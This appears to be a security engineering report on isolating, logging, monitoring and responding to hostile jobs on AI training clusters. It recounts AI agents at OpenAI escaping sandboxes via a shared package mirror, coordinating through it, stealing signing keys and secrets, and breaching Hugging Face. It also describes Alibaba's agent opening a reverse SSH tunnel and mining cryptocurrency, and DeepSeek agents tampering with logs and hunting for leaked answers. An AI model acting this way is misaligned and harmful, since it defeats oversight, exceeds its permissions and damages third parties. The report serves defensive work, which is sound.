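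Her notebook needs one GPU and packages she installs as she goes. Giving her a whole node would leave seven GPUs idle. If other tenants use the node, a virtual machine with one whole GPU is a good compromise, and the site should also divide the direct connections between the GPUs. If everyone on the node belongs to her team, containers on MIG partitions would be cheaper and would still keep colleagues out of one another's GPU memory. Either way, the notebook should shut down when idle and hold only the credentials she needs that day.

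MicroVMs are the best choice for thousands of short-lived sandboxes that run model-written code without a GPU, and OpenAI moved to them after the July 2026 incident. *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox* (Compare the Cloud) describes a good arrangement, in which the code runs in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. A firewall outside the microVM controls its connections, so code that takes over the microVM still can't change the firewall's rules.

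The slower start hardly matters. Based on the times in *Goldilocks Isolation*, a Firecracker microVM takes about 1.85 seconds longer to start than a Docker container, which is 0.18 per cent of the 17.4 minutes that the median container on DeepSeek's platform lasted. A platform that starts three million sandboxes a day would have about 64 more of them starting up at any moment. The memory for each extra kernel is likely to be a larger overhead than the delay. If the site's own machines are virtual and can't safely run microVMs inside them, gVisor is a reasonable alternative because it doesn't need the processor's virtualisation features.

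Short-lived sandboxes also make the hosts easier to patch. Staff can stop sending new work to a few machines, wait for most of the sandboxes on them to finish, and restart those machines with a new kernel while the other machines keep working. For the pretraining run, the same update has to wait for a checkpoint and then stops all 64 nodes.

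## Logging, detection and stopping a job

Isolation limits what a hostile job can reach, but staff still have to notice the job and stop it. This is difficult when the job runs under a valid account and its first steps look like ordinary research.

### What each log records and misses

Suppose the researcher's pretraining job has installed a poisoned package, and at 03:12 one of its nodes tries to connect to an unfamiliar address outside the cluster. Several logs could help staff find out what happened, but each records only part of it.

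| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm accounting | Job number, user, project, nodes, start and end times | What the program did while it ran |
| Kubernetes audit log | Who asked the API server to read or change something, and when | Activity inside a running pod |
| Cloud identity log | Which identity obtained a token or used a role | Use of the token at a service that checks signatures itself |
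| Service access log | Requests to a mirror, registry or bucket, and the account behind them | The job behind a shared account |
| Network flow records | Addresses, ports, times and volumes | The content, and often RDMA traffic |
| Name lookups | The names of the services that programs try to find | Connections straight to a numerical address |
| Node sensor | Programs, file access and connections, with the process responsible | Most activity inside a microVM, and anything after an attacker with root disables the sensor |

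The Kubernetes log needs the most preparation. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the API server records nothing until an administrator supplies a policy, which assigns each kind of request one of four logging levels. "None" skips the request. "Metadata" records the requester, time, action and object. "Request" adds the contents of the request, and "RequestResponse" also adds the reply.

The example audit policy in the documentation uses the highest logging level for pods. This suits a training cluster because a pod's description shows which Secrets it mounts and which service account it uses. The policy records only metadata for Secrets, since a fuller record would copy passwords into the log.

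A busy cluster can lose audit events. By default, a Kubernetes API server that sends its audit events to another machine holds up to 10,000 of them in a buffer and sends an average of at most ten batches a second, each with up to 400 events. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's platform can start more than 5,000 sandboxes a second. If a Kubernetes API server had to record two events for each sandbox at that rate, it would produce 10,000 events a second but could send only 4,000. The buffer would fill in under two seconds, and the server would then drop events.

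Administrators can raise these limits and watch a counter of lost events. They can also make the server refuse requests it can't record, but then a fault in the logging system may stop everyone from starting jobs.

Some changes also bypass the API server, according to the Kubernetes documentation. The kubelet can start pods directly from files in a directory on its node, so an attacker who can write to that directory can start a pod without the API server's permission. Only a sensor on the node is likely to show who wrote the file.

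### Tracing one connection to a person

To trace the 03:12 connection on a Slurm cluster, staff take the node's address and the time from the flow record, then look up which job had the node at that time in the accounting database. If the job had the whole node, this gives them its number, account and project. A job that restarts after a hardware failure keeps its number, so staff should also check the start time.

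When several jobs share a node, staff need the sensor's record of which process opened a given connection. Slurm groups the processes of each job step, so a sensor can save the job number with each event.

The account that submitted a job may belong to a program, so a site needs a register that names a person responsible for each service account. The site could refuse jobs from accounts without an entry. Without the register, staff might spend the first hour of an incident asking colleagues whose job it is.

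On Kubernetes, staff look up which pod had the address at 03:12 and search the audit log for the request that created the pod. If KubeRay made that request, they then look for the earlier request in which the researcher created the Ray cluster. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, each request has a unique ID, so staff can match the records from its different stages.

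Tokens can have traceable numbers too. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* describes an administrator who sees strange requests from an unfamiliar service account. The administrator finds the token's number in the log entries for those requests, then uses it to find the earlier request that issued the token and see who made that request.

These links fail when jobs share a credential and can also fail when containers are short-lived. DeepSeek starts three million sandboxes a day across 160 machines, an average of about one every 4.6 seconds on each machine, and one machine held 1,048 containers at its peak on a sampled day. A flow record that covers a whole minute, or a clock that is a minute wrong, could therefore point to the wrong sandbox. If the sandboxes share their machine's external address, the record may not distinguish them at all.

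Writing the sandbox's number into each record when the event happens is more reliable than working it out from addresses later. DeepSeek's sandbox numbers also encode the machine, so staff can use the number to go straight to that machine.

### How Alibaba traced its ROME agent

Researchers at Alibaba had to connect logs in this way while training ROME, a model for agents that write and run code. In *Let It Flow* (2025), they report that their first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged a burst of violations by the training servers early one morning. The servers had tried to reach internal systems, and some of their traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining.

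The team first suspected a misconfigured outbound rule or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with their system measurements and the records of RL episodes. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model logs for those episodes recorded the agent starting the commands that led to the traffic.

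In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Because the connection starts inside the network, it can let an outside machine in even if the firewall blocks incoming connections. The agent also used training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts didn't include instructions to do either, and the tasks didn't require them.

Matching timestamps alone would be weak evidence, because on a busy system some episode is nearly always running when an alert arrives. The model logs make the explanation much more convincing because they contain the agent's own commands. However, this is one team's account of its own model, and it gives no count of the episodes. It also can't show how much similar activity the firewall missed.

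The team could trace the traffic only because it had kept detailed records of each episode. In its training system, a proxy carries every request from the agent's sandbox to the model, including the full conversation history. Such a proxy is a good place to keep a log because it can record everything the agent is told and everything it does through the model, and commands in the sandbox can't easily alter those records.

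### Keeping logs out of a job's reach

Agents have tried to read and change logs. DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's logs for leaked answers and sent forged requests to the program that runs their commands. DeepSeek blocked both with file and socket rules that apply even to root inside the sandbox. One agent then tried to bypass the rules by swapping the contents of two files, which damaged the file system and made it shut down.

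OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes models that tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. OpenAI also observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Each node should send its log records immediately to a separate collector that accepts new entries but doesn't let nodes change or delete old ones. The collector needs its own administrators and passwords, because otherwise someone who runs the nodes could delete the evidence of their actions. Storage that blocks all deletions before a set date gives further protection.

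An attacker with root can still stop a node from sending records, or make it send false ones. An alarm should go off when the records stop. Staff can also compare the sensor's list of connections with flow records from the network switches. A connection that appears only in the switch records suggests that someone has tampered with the sensor.

*Airlock* (2026) proposes stronger protection for agents. Its design pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one, which handles and records all the agent's network and storage requests. This is meant to preserve the evidence even if an attacker takes over both machines. In tests, it slowed file access and small network messages by less than 15 per cent, but cut network bandwidth by half or more. That overhead is probably acceptable for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but it is too high for a pretraining run. *Airlock*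 also requires modified firmware and kernels, so a site can't simply add it to its existing machines.

Logs need size limits as well. One DeepSeek agent ran a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of the output. A per-job limit keeps one job from filling the disk and leaving no room for other jobs' records.

How long a site should keep logs depends on how long an intrusion might go undetected. In OpenAI's timeline of the July 2026 incident, agents first wrote a file to the package mirror on 20 April, 90 days before the alert that started the company's response. A site that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first two months of that history.

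Keeping everything for years would be expensive, but the most useful records are small. For example, a one-kilobyte summary for each of three million sandboxes a day would take about 1.1 terabytes a year. If a sensor also recorded 1,000 events of 500 bytes for each sandbox, the total would be about 550 terabytes a year. It seems reasonable to keep accounting, identity and administrator records for at least a year and detailed sensor data for about three months. Staff should be able to extend both periods as soon as they suspect an intrusion.

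### Signals worth an alarm

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, matched the published stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to its detection rules. It recommends watching for harmful results, such as a program collecting credentials, even when the program is an approved agent. The advice is sensible for a training cluster, where a hijacked job usually runs under an approved name.

| Signal | What it may mean | Common harmless cause |
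|---|---|---|
| A job calls an identity service it has never used | It is testing or collecting credentials | A new version of a cloud tool |
| A new administrator account appears | Someone wants access that outlasts the job | Planned maintenance |
| A job contacts many internal addresses | It is looking for other systems | A monitoring program |
| One token arrives from two addresses | Someone has copied it | A job that moved to another node |
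| A data-processing program starts a command shell | A malicious file has taken it over | A researcher fixing a bug |
| Someone uses a decoy credential | An intruder is trying whatever keys turn up | A security scan or a curious colleague |

Some of these signals have appeared in real incidents. DeepSeek's agents scanned ports to find package mirrors, and OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

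Elastic also lists signs that the intruder is an agent rather than a person. These include repeating a command seconds after it succeeded, following a skilled attack with a malformed command, and searching for the name of a benchmark. These signs are too unreliable to justify blocking a job, but they can warn staff that other jobs in the same run may be doing the same thing.

A *decoy credential* is a key or password that looks real but gives access to nothing. Staff put it where an intruder would look, such as a settings file that no program needs. If someone tries to use it, the service that receives it raises an alarm. If each location has a different decoy, the alarm also shows where the intruder found it. Staff should keep a private list of the decoys so they don't mistake one for a real leak.

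Decoys take little effort to set up, but they don't detect an intruder who takes only the credentials the job already uses. An agent that is repeatedly penalised for using decoys might also learn to recognise them instead of learning to leave credentials alone. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but has published no results.

### Why most alarms are false

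Hostile jobs are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a cluster runs 50,000 jobs a day, one job in a million is hostile, and a detector catches 99 per cent of hostile jobs but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

- Hostile jobs: 50,000 × 0.000001 = 0.05 a day, or one every 20 days.
- Detected hostile jobs: 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 a day, still about one every 20 days.
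- False alarms: 50,000 × 0.001 = 50 a day, or 1,000 every 20 days.

About one alarm in 1,000 is real. Reviewing the alarms at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours of staff time a day. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. If the detector stopped jobs automatically, it would stop about 18,000 harmless jobs a year.

Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001 per cent would help far more, because there would be only one false alarm every two days and about one alarm in 11 would be real.

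A decoy that catches few intruders can therefore be more useful than a detector that catches nearly all of them. Suppose 30 per cent of hostile jobs use the decoy, and one harmless job in a million touches it by accident. Nearly one in four alarms would be real, and the cluster would have only one about every 15 days, so staff could investigate each one fully.

The same detector can also produce a much higher share of true alarms on agents' sandboxes, if agents misbehave more often than other jobs. If one sandbox in 1,000 did something unauthorised, 50,000 sandboxes would produce about 50 true alarms and 50 false ones a day. A site should therefore set its alarms separately for each kind of job.

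There is little evidence of how accurate detectors are on real clusters. Li and colleagues' AEGIS raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39 per cent per workflow at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 harmless jobs without an alarm.

Elastic demonstrated its tools by replaying the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data, but did not report detection rates. OpenAI now uses *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which an automated system examines a model's written reasoning and its actions. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what to look for, and did not report a false-alarm rate.

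### Who may stop a job

Detection only helps if someone acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the breach.

OpenAI has since set out a stricter procedure. Its chain-of-thought monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Anyone paged may end the experiment themselves, and should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also developing a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its serious alerts now also page a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

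The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on those who want the job to continue, which is right for severe alerts but would be unworkable for 50 false alarms a day. Mistakenly pausing the researcher's run for half an hour would waste 256 GPU-hours, and might also break connections between the nodes and force the job to restart from a checkpoint.

Automatic responses should start with steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. If a pretraining job uses a decoy credential, software can immediately block the job's outside connections, which the training program shouldn't need, and leave the job running while a person investigates. Pausing a sandbox is much less disruptive than pausing a pretraining job, so software can do it immediately.

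The person on call needs permission to block, pause or cancel any job without first asking its owner, whose account may have been stolen. A site should also decide in advance who may approve a restart, since the researcher waiting for results has an interest in restarting early. OpenAI's planned protocol assigns responsibility for this decision and for decisions about isolating systems and notifying other organisations.

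### Isolate the job or revoke its credentials

Whether to revoke a job's credentials or isolate the job first depends on where the intruder is. A job that has not been isolated may obtain new credentials after staff revoke the old ones. If staff isolate the job first, an intruder who has already copied a token can keep using it from elsewhere.

In most cases, isolating the job first seems best. Blocking its network connections can take seconds and also prevents it from requesting new tokens. Staff should then tell the issuer to stop renewing the job's credentials and revoke the existing ones. If the logs show that someone is using a token from an address outside the job, staff should revoke that token first, because isolating the job won't cut off that person's access. If two people are on call, they can do both tasks at the same time.

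If the intruder has copied a signing key, neither step is enough and the site has to replace the key. Staff should also assume that the intruder read every other secret the job could access. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew were affected and then began replacing others as a precaution.

If several agents are working on the same evaluation, stopping one leaves the others running. OpenAI is building tools to stop all jobs of one type, all copies of one agent, or all runs of one task.

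### Preserving evidence

Cancelling a job can destroy the best evidence. The processes end, the node's memory is lost, and the scheduler's clean-up script may delete temporary files and reset the GPUs. Staff should isolate the job, pause it, and copy its memory and disk before ending it. On Slurm, they should prevent the clean-up script from running and keep other jobs off the node.

DeepSeek's platform can freeze all of a container's processes, or save a microVM's memory and state before shutting it down. It uses these functions to free memory when training stops temporarily, but they are also most of what a site would need to preserve a suspicious sandbox almost immediately. The saved copies will contain passwords and perhaps model weights, so they need at least as much protection as the original job.

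Copying the memory of all 64 nodes in the pretraining run would take a long time and a lot of storage. Staff could copy the memory of the one or two nodes that triggered the alarm, save the logs from the rest, and mark recent checkpoints as suspect so that nobody resumes from them. If the intruder is still causing harm, stopping the harm matters more than making a complete copy.

Responders should also save material in outside accounts before removing it. OpenAI preserved files from an outside account that its agents had used, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. It contacted Hugging Face the same day, and the two companies discovered they were probably investigating the same incident.

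Investigators may also need AI to go through the evidence. According to Elastic, Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct about 17,600 actions because the safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack material it needed to analyse. A site that expects to investigate agents should have a suitable model ready on its own machines, separate from the cluster under investigation.

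## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: design faults, alerts and repairs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They reached the internet through OpenAI's package mirror and looked for solutions to their tasks. At Hugging Face, they gained administrator access to parts of the infrastructure and copied private data and source code. They later took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no person directed these actions and they did not affect customers' data.

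### The sandbox OpenAI meant to build

OpenAI ran the test on an internal platform that gave each run its own container. In the container, an agent could use a command shell, Python and, if the task required it, a browser or a package installer. Staff set the network rules outside the container and varied them from job to job. For ExploitGym, agents were supposed to use the network only to install packages, through a mirror that OpenAI ran on Artifactory.

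In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated". The agents had separate containers and no direct internet connection, but every container could connect to the same mirror, which could connect to the internet.

OpenAI says the design balanced security against usefulness, based on what the company understood of the threat at the time. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that nobody had designed the sandbox for hostile code and that giving every agent access to one networked component, the mirror, was bad design. He seems right about the mirror, because the agents started leaving one another files there using the access OpenAI had given them, without needing a software flaw.

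OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Testing can't rule out such flaws. Designers therefore have to assume that a service like the mirror will fail, and limit what an attacker could reach from it.

### Design faults at OpenAI

Many research jobs shared one credential for the mirror, although OpenAI wanted its network controls to show which model had made each connection. On 26 June, agents used this ordinary credential and a flaw in the mirror to gain administrator access. Separate credentials would have let staff trace the first misuse to one run, though they would not have removed the flaw.

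The mirror also accepted files from jobs, and jobs could make it a confused deputy by inducing it to fetch from addresses they chose. Together the two faults were worse, because an agent that used the mirror to reach the internet could leave instructions on it for other agents. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access through the mirror to 26 May, and by 26 June agents were sharing the method. If the mirror had not accepted files from jobs, each agent would probably have had to find the fetching flaw for itself.

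On 13 July, agents took over the mirror and copied the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found the key in a part of the mirror's storage that anyone could read. They used it to sign a new administrator token and took control of the mirror without another break-in, much as an attacker could with a stolen MUNGE key.

Another fault was that the test, ExploitGym, included 198 tasks (22 per cent of its 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed through the mirror. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join these exchanges the longer it let them work. The company is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This should reduce attempts to escape a sandbox,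 but it doesn't make the sandbox more secure.

OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations, which were among the jobs where a model was most likely to attack something.

### The shared connector at Hugging Face

The intruders got into Hugging Face through the software that processes users' datasets. They then used credentials to get much further. One of the most damaging credentials belonged to a connector in a tool for managing access to Kubernetes clusters.

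noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of Hugging Face's own account, reports that several internal clusters shared this connector. A set-up error had also put its account in system:masters, Kubernetes' group for unrestricted administrators. The security company Anzenna describes the same fault.

OpenAI's report supports part of this. It describes how agents stole the connector's credential, which revealed about 54 Kubernetes destinations. It calls the access they first gained this way administrator-equivalent but read-only. Within hours, however, agents had created pods in two connected clusters.

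Hugging Face could have limited the damage by using a separate credential for each cluster, so that a thief who stole one would have gained access to only one cluster. It could also have limited the damage by granting ordinary permissions instead of an administrator's, which would have let the thief do much less in each cluster.

The other weaknesses were just as familiar. Pods could reach the cloud metadata service, and a compromised pod could read Secrets, including a token-signing key and a key to the company's private network. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the remedies are still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. Least privilege would probably have helped most, because agents obtained signing keys at both companies and could make new tokens when old ones expired.

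### What each alert could have shown

OpenAI's first warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the mirror and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. These observations would have justified blocking the mirror's outside connections immediately. But the leaders who handled the incident in early July did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

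On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported port scanning from inside the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

A model in a hacking test is supposed to look for targets, so this alarm may have looked like ordinary noise. But the responders knew that the agents were working through a service shared with other jobs. Checking the mirror's list of accounts would probably have shown that the alarm was not noise, because agents had created two administrator accounts there the previous evening.

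The agents' activity overloaded the mirror, which stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and settings that had been changed, which showed that someone had gained administrator access. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt mirror was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. By then, new jobs no longer received the shared credential, and staff had blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators.

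This repair closed one route, but the rebuilt mirror could still connect to the internet and accepted some requests from users who had not logged in. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror started, and were exchanging messages through the mirror later that day. The storage OpenAI had preserved probably contained the earlier messages. If staff had read them before restarting the tests, they might have seen that the agents had been using the mirror to reach the internet.

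OpenAI describes no further alert until 19 July. In the meantime, agents broke into Hugging Face, where several security systems produced signals. According to noze, Hugging Face should have raised the alerts' priority but did not, and nobody connected the signals while the attack was developing. Hugging Face says its AI-assisted triage eventually connected them and exposed the intrusion. About two and a half days, mostly over a weekend, passed between when the agents first read files on its servers and when the security team cut their network access on 13 July.

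Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. If OpenAI had searched its outbound traffic for connections to Hugging Face then, it might have found its link to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators told OpenAI on 20 July that they had found the name of OpenAI's mirror in their evidence.

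The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual requests from identities linked to the mirror. Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud account, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained root on a cluster node.

Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, responders might have paused the run by about 12:33, more than two hours before the secrets were stolen, according to OpenAI. The alert arrived just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. Staffing may have contributed, though OpenAI doesn't mention it.

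By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs and connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The company's shorter account, published the same day, says they "should have", which fits the evidence better.

### Emergency measures and longer repairs

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked its container platform's access to the mirror and initially denied all outbound connections from the platform's jobs. It also required every job there to run in a microVM. Responders disabled 311 sections of the mirror that agents had used for messages and began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

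Stopping the model that had driven most of the attack took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all jobs using that family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. OpenAI moved the models' weights to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. An up-to-date list of the checkpoint each job uses would make such a shutdown quicker and more certain.

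OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists its longer-term repairs under the heading "Changes made", but much of the text describes unfinished work. The table separates the completed changes from the unfinished ones.

| Area | In place by 26 August | Under way or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Shared services | OpenAI removed the mirror from the container platform | Isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk jobs can reach |
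| Network | High-risk jobs may have no direct or indirect internet access; OpenAI deleted private links to the web cache | Limiting all research clusters to approved destinations |
| Monitoring | OpenAI requires reasoning monitors for tool-using RL training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Covering every job in which a model has tools; adding more sensors on the nodes |
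| Response | Severe alerts page staff, who are expected to follow the 30-minute rule | Automatic shutdown if nobody responds; clearer rules on who must act |
| Testing | Existing security teams have begun assessing the new controls | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models to find weaknesses |

The middle column lists OpenAI's requirements and statements, and the company gives no figures on how fully its teams have applied them. It says some research jobs were slowly resuming under the new controls while others needed more work. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI calls the delays and costs significant but does not quantify them.

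OpenAI also found, in its own preliminary experiments, that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The word "could" suggests that the reduction was not always so large. The instructions are easy enough to add that they are worth using in any test that doesn't require leaving them out. They can't replace the sandbox, though, because even a rare attempt can do great damage.

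Hugging Face reported more of its repairs as finished. By 16 July, it had fixed both faults in its dataset software, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the credentials it knew were affected and tightened its admission rules. According to noze, it also blocked pods throughout the cluster from reaching the metadata service.

Logs and digests helped Hugging Face establish the extent of the damage. Published images and packages still matched their expected digests, and network flow records ruled out bulk copying of an internal database. Finding the stolen credentials was harder because the agents had disguised much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding that traffic. A site that replaced only the credentials found by the simple search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

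### How far outsiders have checked the accounts

Most of this evidence comes from the two companies, but their findings corroborate each other on the central point. OpenAI found that the agents' files included two credentials Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. Both companies' investigations also found the same outside account.

There is less outside evidence on whether the repairs work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment. Their review concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's investigation process or its planned repairs. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it for the incident response.

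OpenAI also presented the incident at the Black Hat security conference. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* points out that press reports of that talk gave different sequences of events and that outsiders could not verify either version.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The three incidents that Anthropic found in its own evaluations had a simpler cause. Somebody had left internet access open by mistake. *Every credential was a read* (2026), by the identity security vendor Delinea, notes that the models reached production systems at all three organisations.

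Anthropic's new isolation checks address that mistake, but a basic check for direct internet access would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI had blocked that access correctly. Anthropic's retirement of some shared services addresses a fault more like the one in OpenAI's mirror. Anthropic's changes, like OpenAI's repairs, are self-reported.

Anthropic's other recommendation is to have the model search its own sandbox for weaknesses under supervision. This would have had a better chance of exposing the mirror's flaws, since OpenAI's agents found several of them unprompted.

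## Choosing controls and judging whether they suffice

Few sites can put every defence in place, and the value of one defence often depends on which others are present. Sites can compare defences using an *attack graph*, in which each point is an identity, a machine running the job, or a service. An arrow from one point to another means that an attacker who controls the first can *act as* the second, *change code run by* it, or *fetch through* it, as a job fetches packages through a mirror.

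### What one job can reach

Finding a job's reach takes a short procedure:

1. Write the compromised job on a list.
2. Take a point from the list and follow every arrow that leaves it. Add each point you arrive at, unless it is already there.
3. Repeat step 2 until you have followed the arrows from every point on the list.

The list then contains everything the job can reach. A computer follows each arrow only once, so a laptop can handle a graph with millions of arrows.

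Here is an invented cluster with ten points, on which an attacker controls an evaluation job.

| From | Arrow | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation job | Can act as | Shared storage account | The job holds a key that many jobs use |
| Evaluation job | Can fetch through | Package mirror | The job installs packages |
| Evaluation job | Can change code run by | Pretraining job | The mirror accepts uploads, and the pretraining job installs from it |
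| Evaluation job | Can fetch through | Controller | The controller fetches any Secret that the job's description names |
| Package mirror | Can fetch through | Internet | The mirror downloads packages on demand |
| Controller | Can act as | Pretraining account | Its role covers Secrets in every namespace |
| Controller | Can act as | Publishing account | The same role |
| Controller | Can act as | Notebook account | The same role |
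| Pretraining job | Can act as | Pretraining account | The job holds the account's token |
| Pretraining account | Can change code run by | Pretraining job | The account can replace the checkpoint from which the job resumes |
| Shared storage account | Can fetch through | Model registry | The key opens the registry's storage |
| Publishing account | Can fetch through | Model registry | The account publishes finished models |

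The evaluation job reaches four points directly and the other five in one more step, so its reach is nine. Staff are considering three changes. Per-job credentials would remove the first arrow in the table, and a read-only mirror would remove the third. A narrower controller role would remove the controller's three arrows.

| Changes | Points within reach | Is the model registry within reach? |
|---|---|---|
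| None | 9 | Yes |
| Read-only mirror | 9 | Yes |
| Per-job credentials | 8 | Yes |
| Narrower controller role | 7 | Yes |
| Read-only mirror and per-job credentials | 8 | Yes |
| Read-only mirror and narrower role | 5 | Yes |
| Per-job credentials and narrower role | 5 | No |
| All three | 3 | No |

Narrowing the controller's role helps most on its own, putting two points out of the attacker's reach. Making the mirror read-only removes none by itself, because the attacker can still get to the pretraining job through the controller, but it removes two more once the controller's role is narrower. The third change removes one point by itself. Together the three remove six, so a team that tried each change alone and kept only the best would miss two-thirds of the benefit.

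Counting points also treats a notebook account as equally important as the company's final weights. Two of the pairs leave five points within an attacker's reach, but only one of those pairs protects the registry. Staff should therefore decide which points matter before they compare totals.

### The smallest set of arrows to remove

If the registry is what matters, staff need to know the fewest arrows they can remove to cut it off. By Menger's theorem, a result from graph theory, this number equals the largest number of routes to the registry that have no arrow in common. The example has two such routes, one through the shared storage account and one through the controller and the publishing account, so staff have to remove at least two arrows. They can do it with two by taking the shared key away from the job and stopping the controller from reading the publishing account's Secret.

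The evaluation job can reach the internet only through the mirror, so closing that route would be enough to cut it off. None of the three changes closes it, so staff would also have to turn off the mirror's live downloads.

Some arrows cost far more to remove than others. If staff give each arrow a cost, standard algorithms can find the cheapest set to remove instead of the smallest. Real changes often remove several arrows at once, which makes the problem harder, but when the list of changes is short, a computer can simply try every combination. Three changes have eight combinations, as in the table, and even 20 have only about a million.

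A simple graph can also exaggerate the danger, because each arrow counts as sufficient by itself. A stolen token, for example, may work only from a particular network. Staff can account for this by drawing the arrow only where an attacker would have both the token and access to that network.

### Arrows that nobody has drawn

Software can collect most of the arrows. BloodHound, from the security company SpecterOps, maps which accounts can take control of which others in Microsoft's directory services, where many companies keep their staff accounts. KubeHound, from the monitoring company Datadog, does the same for Kubernetes and includes known ways to escape a container. Neither was built for Slurm keys, package mirrors or experiment trackers, so a training cluster's staff would have to add many of those arrows themselves.

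A more serious limit of both tools is that they draw arrows only for permissions and known weaknesses, so their graphs omit unknown vulnerabilities. A graph of OpenAI's research cluster in spring 2026 could have shown that agents fetched packages through the mirror, but not that they could become the mirror's administrators, because nobody yet knew of the flaw that made this possible.

Staff can partly make up for this by assuming that each service in turn has been compromised. Suppose the site in the example has made all three changes, and an attacker then takes over the mirror through an unknown flaw. The attacker can alter the packages that the pretraining job installs, so the job and its account come back within reach and the total rises from three to five, though the registry stays safe. This suggests a fourth control, which is to check each package's digest against a list that the mirror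 can't change. If the attacker takes over the controller instead, the total stays at three, provided that the narrower role is limited to the job's own namespace.

An attack graph also needs arrows for people and buildings. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the security company Irregular and the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. The study included a method if there was evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public (RAND, 2024). The list is useful for checking a graph that a program has built from permissions alone.

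### When layers fail together

Sites usually guard against unknown flaws with several layers of defence. Suppose an attacker has to get past three controls and each fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose that in 1 per cent of cases a single cause defeats all three. The chance that everything fails becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01 per cent. This is 81 times the chance without the common cause, which accounts for nearly all of the new figure. Adding a fourth control that the same cause also defeats would lower the figure only to about 1.00 per cent, whereas adding one that fails 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons would lower it to 0.05 per cent.

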